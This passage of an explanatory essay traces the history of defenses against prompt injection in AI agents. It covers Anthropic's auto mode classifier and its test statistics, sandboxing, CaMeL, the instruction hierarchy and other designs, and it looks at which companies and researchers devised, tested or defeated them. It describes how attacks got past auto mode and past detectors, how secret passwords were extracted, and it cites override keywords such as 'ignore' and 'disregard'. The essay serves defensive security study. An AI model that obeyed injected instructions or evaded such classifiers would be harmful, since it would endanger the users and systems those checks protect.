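*Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code (2026)* describes two checks. When Claude reads a file, web page or other tool result, probes scan it for injected instructions and add a warning to Claude's context if they detect something suspicious. Before Claude runs a tool, a classifier checks whether the action fits the user's request and whether it is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier also receives information about that environment, such as whether a code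 repository is public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. To take one of those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

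This makes false alarms less disruptive than they were with the detectors that vendors sold in 2023 and 2024. A detector that wrongly flags an email may stop the whole task, but an agent can often find another way to do the work when one of its actions is wrongly blocked. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistakes.

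Anthropic first compared auto mode with the human approval it replaces. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
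| **Person allowed it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would barely have helped, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. The testers also became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

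The testers worked on someone else's project in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting their own files. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which fits Willison's 2023 prediction of careless approval. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, however, so people seem to review carefully when the decision is rarer and more interesting. That may be why Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, despite the poor results in its study.

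### Zero successes in 720 attempts

The study of human reviewers used dangerous commands, not prompt injections. To test injections, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

A true success rate of zero isn't the only explanation for that result. If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, all 720 would still fail about 6% of the time:

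(1 − 0.004)<sup>720</sup> ≈ 0.06

The test is therefore compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true rate of up to about 0.4% for each model. But ten attempts at the same scenario aren't really independent, so each scenario could instead be counted once. Zero out of 72 is then compatible with weaknesses in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

The comparison without auto mode is a bigger problem for Anthropic's claim. When Trajectory Labs turned the safeguards off, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce no success about half the time, so this test gives almost no evidence of what the classifier added. The attacks were also easier to resist because the attacker had practiced on the older Opus 4.7 and not on any of the tested models.

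OpenAI's result in the same test is more informative about this kind of safeguard. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access, and 5.83% of the time when Codex used Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, so the second rate may have changed.

Anthropic's browser tests provide the best evidence that auto mode itself works. Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, the number fell from 81 to one. Earlier safeguards had achieved much less. Anthropic had reported that its old ones lowered the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

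### Whether judging actions answers the objections

The detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated mostly relied on the wording of a text, which an attacker can change. A classifier given the user's request and a proposed upload of a password to an unknown server has better evidence of an attack than one given only the email that prompted the upload.

Google had already used a similar idea in Chrome. In December 2025, it described a second model that reviews each action the browser's AI agent proposes. This model sees information about the action but not the web page, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Google said the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design. Chrome's version is less strict than either, because the model that plans the actions still reads the page and the reviewer is a language model that can make mistakes. Google also limits which websites the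 agent can read from or act on during a task, and uses spotlighting despite its poor results against adaptive attackers.

Auto mode's mistakes have been measured too. The AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones the classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic says that these attacks were deliberately difficult and that the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

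Auto mode therefore fails Willison's 2022 standard, under which even a filter that catches 99% of attacks isn't good enough. The new evidence weakens the broader case against classifiers, because one that reviews actions clearly did better than people and stopped most of the browser attacks that had fooled the models. But it doesn't show that such a classifier would stop an attacker with the time and access that Nasr and colleagues had. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote their study, also contributed to Anthropic's article, so the company knows how demanding such a test can be.

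Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that "defeating the lethal trifecta" would have been a better title for the article. Willison hoped this was true but wanted more independent confirmation, because auto mode leaves every part of the trifecta in place. He agreed auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but doubted that any classifier could recognize a harmful action that looked like a normal part of setting up a software project.

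Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 that got past auto mode and, by his account, worked 80% of the time. Although the attack still puts developers' computers at risk, Willison later accepted a reader's point that it wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker.

Willison and Rehberger both recommend running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. The developer restricts its network connections and keeps passwords, access keys and personal files outside it. The agent can then run a harmful command without reaching anything valuable, even if the model and the classifier both make a mistake. Sandboxing applies the same principle as Lockdown Mode to a coding agent and has a similar drawback. An agent that has to publish code or update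 a customer database needs some real access, and the developer has to decide how much. Auto mode can run inside the sandbox and check how the agent uses that access.

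## Which contributors produced the ideas, the tests and the products

By 2026 the most widely used defenses came from the companies that run AI assistants, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but many of the ideas behind them started outside those companies.

The table traces ten ideas to their first public statement. Employers are those at the time of publication, and the column on earlier work includes influences that other researchers pointed out later. The last three columns apply the three meanings of "durable".

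| Idea | First public statement | Authors' employers | Earlier work credited | Outside tests | Resists adaptive attackers | Still in use | Later designs build on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail classifier | Discussed in September 2022, products from 2023 | Security vendors, then large companies | Varies by product | Hackett and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly |
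| Dual-LLM pattern | April 2023 | None (independent blogger) | Confused deputy | CaMeL's designers, on paper | Protects the plan but not the data | Influenced Chrome | Yes |
| StruQ | February 2024 | UC Berkeley | Telephone signaling | Jia and colleagues | No | Through its successors | Yes |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | Microsoft | BIPIA | Shi and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues | No | Yes, in Chrome | Mainly a point of comparison |
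| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | OpenAI | StruQ, Willison, BIPIA | Jia and colleagues; Ye and colleagues | No | Yes, at OpenAI | Yes |
| CaMeL | March 2025 | Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich | Dual-LLM pattern, information-flow research | Ma and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | So far, in limited tests | Influenced Chrome | Yes |
| Progent | April 2025 | UC Berkeley and others | Least privilege | Narisetty and colleagues; Ma and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Mostly, in limited tests | LaunchSafe builds similar tools | Too early to tell |
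| FIDES | May 2025 | Microsoft | Biba's integrity model | Narisetty and colleagues reviewed it but did not attack it | Unknown | Yes, at Microsoft | Yes |
| Lethal trifecta | June 2025 | None (independent blogger) | His own 2023 rules on links and images | Ayush Paul found a gap in a related Anthropic rule | Yes, if the rules have no gaps | Lockdown Mode uses the same principle | Yes |
| AI review of each action | Google, December 2025 | Google, later Anthropic | Dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL | Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic; Johann Rehberger | Partly | Yes | Too early to tell |

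One could split or merge several of these rows, so the number of ideas credited to each contributor is approximate. Even so, an independent blogger had two of the ideas, and security vendors led on only one, the guardrail classifier. Vendors didn't start the public discussion of guardrail classifiers either. Willison's first post on prompt injection already included an input that fooled a detector, while *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) dates Protect AI's detector Rebuff to May 2023.

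Credit for a single design can be hard to divide. *CaMeLoT* traces CaMeL's isolation of the planning model to Willison, and its tracking of each value's origin to academic research on information flow, including a 1977 paper by Denning and Denning.

### The same people on different papers

AgentDojo has six authors, CaMeL ten and *The Attacker Moves Second* fourteen. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is the only person on all three papers. Edoardo Debenedetti is first author on AgentDojo and CaMeL. Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and Andreas Terzis worked with Tramèr on CaMeL and again on *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 retest. By then the five worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and a startup called the AI Sequrity Company.

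By 2025, Shumailov had left Google DeepMind and was running the startup, according to the notice for a talk at Cambridge, *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* A copy of Debenedetti's homepage lists him as a research scientist at the startup while he finishes a doctorate under Tramèr.

The retest team also had links to other defenses. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ with Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and David Wagner. By 2025 Sitawarin was at Google DeepMind and ran the retest's search-based attack, which beat Meta SecAlign, a model that Chen and Wagner had helped build. Kai Xiao of OpenAI, who co-wrote the instruction hierarchy paper, helped the competing companies work together on the retest.

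These connections probably improved the attacks, because people who have built a defense know where to look for weaknesses. But they also mean that the team had ties to some of the defenses it could have tested. The twelve it tested included StruQ, which a team member had co-written, but not CaMeL or the instruction hierarchy. The team gave a reasonable explanation for leaving out CaMeL, and it also attacked GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI had probably trained with some form of the hierarchy. Still, the separate tests by Jia and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues matter more for judging CaMeL and the hierarchy.

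Debenedetti and Tramèr published AgentDojo nine months before CaMeL and then used it to measure CaMeL. Nothing suggests that they designed the benchmark to suit a system that didn't exist yet, but the same assumptions about how agents work may have shaped both. Few of AgentDojo's tasks require a change of plan, and Li and colleagues had to build a new benchmark to show how badly CaMeL handled such changes.

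Some of CaMeL's designers have since worked on that problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before choosing each action, so hostile text there can influence the choice. In the new design, a trusted model writes a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each screen it expects. An injection can't add an action to the plan, but the agent may get stuck if it reaches a screen the model didn't foresee.

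Researchers at the University of Cambridge, the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, ETH Zurich and the AI Sequrity Company wrote that paper. Tramèr is still at the university where he worked on AgentDojo, while Shumailov has moved from a large AI company to a startup. They are working on the same line of research, so a label such as "university" or "vendor" is little help in explaining where this design came from.

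### Designing, measuring, breaking and shipping

Designing a defense takes fewer resources than testing one or building it into a product. Willison devised the dual-LLM pattern without a laboratory, and he said in June 2025 that he had never had the patience to write a formal paper on prompt injection. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind still cited his posts in their papers. He has also kept reviewing other people's defenses, and by September 2026 his site had 163 posts about prompt injection. His influence comes from these years of public criticism as well as from his two designs.

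Universities did much of the work on benchmarks, often with companies. Microsoft worked with two Chinese universities on BIPIA, and ETH Zurich worked with Invariant Labs on AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo's code, which let competing groups test one another's systems. Lakera's PINT test may contain better attacks, but outsiders can't use it in the same way because it is private.

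Breaking defenses takes very different resources depending on the target. Nasr and colleagues describe how their members divided the work:

- Milad Nasr of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic proposed training a model to find attacks. Three researchers at Google DeepMind had independently suggested something similar.
- Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie of HackAPrompt proposed adding human attackers, together with Tramèr, and organized the contest.
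- Sitawarin built the search program, drawing on earlier results that two Google DeepMind colleagues had obtained with the company's AlphaEvolve system.

No single university group in this history had the same combination of computing power, access to models and human attackers. Jia and colleagues, for instance, had the resources for only 75 automated test cases. But individuals have found serious problems with much less. Ayush Paul, Håkon Måløy and Johann Rehberger each found a way around the protections in a major company's product. They could do this because the products were available to try.

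Only the companies that control a product can ship a defense in it, and they have taken ideas from many sources, sometimes changing them. OpenAI lists the instruction hierarchy and automated searches for new attacks among its current protections. Google credited Willison's dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL when it described Chrome's defenses, though Chrome uses a looser version of Willison's pattern. Meta's Rule of Two was inspired by the lethal trifecta and by the Chrome team's Rule of 2 for code that handles untrustworthy input, as Willison explains.

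### What vendors contributed

Security vendors look weaker in the table than they should, because it lists only defenses. They also supplied attacks, ran tests and reported flaws.

Lakera's game Gandalf helped OpenAI test the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a secret password, then used attacks from the game to try to extract it. The model's training hadn't covered password theft, and the attacks came from outside OpenAI, so this test is more convincing than those using attacks OpenAI generated.

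Participants in HackAPrompt's contest also supplied attacks for the 2025 retest, of which 265 succeeded against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. Without these results, the developers could have blamed the defenses' failure on an unusually powerful search program.

Other security vendors tested products. Mindgard staff found weaknesses in other companies' detectors and reported them to the makers. PromptArmor disclosed flaws in AI products. Gray Swan helped Anthropic build a benchmark, and Trajectory Labs tested auto mode. Each of these companies benefits when customers worry about prompt injection, so their choice of targets and headlines deserves some suspicion. Their work is most useful when others can repeat it.

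Vendors didn't all recommend filters, either. Hamiel (2023), in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design*, argued that developers should assume they can't fully prevent the attack. Hamiel worked at the security company Kudelski Security and published this advice a month after Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern. It has three steps, called Refrain, Restrict and Trap:

- **Refrain** means not using a language model where ordinary software would do the job.
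- **Restrict** means limiting the model's permissions and the untrusted data it reads. An injection that deletes one person's email is bad, but one that deletes a whole company's email is far worse.
- **Trap** means checking what goes into the model and what comes out. Hamiel warned that such checks are very hard to get right.

This was good advice, similar to what Willison and Rehberger recommend for coding agents in 2026. But it applies least privilege in general terms and doesn't specify an architecture that another team could build and test.

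### Preamble's early patent filings

Preamble is the best candidate for a vendor that devised a lasting design first. On 4 May 2022, the day after it reported the attack to OpenAI, it filed a provisional patent application on ways to prevent it. It filed another eight days later. A later filing based on both, *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input*, describes three methods:

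- A classifier finds commands in the user's text and flags or deletes them before the model reads the text.
- Software tags each token with its source, and training penalizes the model for following any instruction that contains even one token from the user.
- Trusted and untrusted text use separate, incompatible sets of tokens.

Much of this is similar to later defenses. The classifier is an early guardrail, the tags and penalties resemble the training behind the instruction hierarchy, and the separate tokens are meant to achieve the same separation as *ASIDE*.

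The methods are cruder than later ones. The filing lists "ignore" and "disregard" as harmful words, and Li and Liu later found that detectors raised false alarms because they relied on such words. Taken literally, the training rule would also stop a chatbot from speaking Spanish when a user asked, but OpenAI's hierarchy allows this.

The dates are uncertain too. Provisional applications aren't public when a company files them, and the later filing may include ideas Preamble added afterwards. Preamble's chief executive recalls that the company designed the split between trusted and untrusted tokens at the time. That makes an early date plausible, although the company has an interest in claiming one.

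Later designs show no sign of drawing on this work. The papers on spotlighting and the instruction hierarchy don't cite Preamble. OpenAI had received the company's report, but Preamble's published timeline mentions sending only the attack and further examples of it, not the proposed fixes. Preamble may have had some of these ideas before anyone else without moving the field forward.

AgentDojo's tool filter is another possible exception, because some of the benchmark's authors also worked at Invariant Labs. But 14 months earlier, Willison had proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses tools. On the available evidence, no security vendor was first to publish a defense design with lasting influence.

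### Access, secrecy and what customers buy

It is doubtful that vendors had less talented researchers, because people moved between universities, AI companies and startups. Several other explanations fit the record.

Access to the model explains part of the difference, mainly why OpenAI could deploy a trained defense to so many users. OpenAI could retrain its own models, which a startup protecting someone else's chatbot usually can't do. But access doesn't explain who had the idea. Berkeley researchers trained StruQ on small open models two months before OpenAI published the hierarchy, and Bolliger and Jäger later trained their own hierarchy at a university. A vendor could have done the same. Access also doesn't explain why vendors didn't propose the dual-LLM pattern, which needs no retraining.

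A list built from public papers may miss some vendors' inventions, because vendors keep some of their work secret. Preamble withheld its exact attack methods in 2022 and sought patents. Preamble (2024) announced that a patent gave it exclusive rights to its method, and the company now offers a license. Lakera keeps its detector closed, as do the makers of most products that Palit and Woods identified.

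But outsiders can test a product even when its method is secret, and a much better method should produce much better results. Instead, Lakera Guard missed nearly half of the attacks in Li and Liu's test, and Google's closed Model Armor failed against adaptive attackers about as often as detectors that anyone can download. These tests covered only a few products, so an untested one could still contain a better method. Patents also fit the secrecy explanation poorly, because they must eventually be published.

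The most convincing explanation for why vendors concentrated on classifiers is that customers wanted products that didn't require redesigning their assistants. A customer can add a detector to a finished assistant, but would have to rebuild it to use CaMeL. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* calls guardrails the most common protection against prompt injection. It then describes three more promising approaches, including the instruction hierarchy, and credits them to the research community.

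Protect AI's *A Tale of Two LLMs* (2023) praised the dual-LLM pattern three weeks after Willison proposed it and predicted that securing LLM applications would require new architectures. But it also warned that the pattern would make systems more complex, and it ended by promoting the company's tools for tracking the components of an AI system. By then the company also had Rebuff. So Protect AI knew about the alternative early and still built products that customers could add to their existing systems.

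Larger security companies later bought both Protect AI and Lakera, which suggests this was a sensible business decision. The acquisitions don't prove what customers wanted, because companies can have many motives for an acquisition and none of this evidence includes a customer survey. Vendors may also have preferred detectors because a small team can build one quickly.

### Mechanism and employer

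The type of employer did not determine how well a defense worked. Microsoft produced spotlighting, the guardrail classifier Azure Prompt Shield, and FIDES. Outsiders got past the first two, while FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every AgentDojo injection in Microsoft's own tests.

Google and UC Berkeley also each helped produce one defense that failed and one that did better. Adaptive attackers beat Google's Model Armor, but CaMeL, which Google DeepMind developed with ETH Zurich, has so far resisted the attackers who have tried it. Berkeley researchers helped create StruQ, which failed, and Progent, which mostly held up. Model Armor and StruQ depended on a model to recognize or ignore an attack, while CaMeL and Progent used ordinary code to restrict the agent's actions.

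The defenses didn't face equally strong tests. Nobody has attacked CaMeL with the resources of the 2025 retest, and no outside team has published an adaptive attack on FIDES. But when Ma and colleagues ran their automated attacker against both kinds of defense, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, it succeeded far more often against the classifier PIGuard than against Progent or CaMeL. University researchers had worked on all three, which is further evidence that a defense's mechanism mattered more than where its researchers worked. However, CaMeL completed far fewer of the users' tasks, so this comparison favors it only on security.

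The employer still influences which mechanism a team chooses. Model makers can retrain a model, and companies that own an assistant can remove one of its tools. A university group can spend two years on a design that no customer has asked for. A startup that protects other companies' software has fewer options, and a filter is the easiest one to sell. That may be changing, since the AI Sequrity Company has helped extend CaMeL, and LaunchSafe is building tools that enforce rules outside the model.
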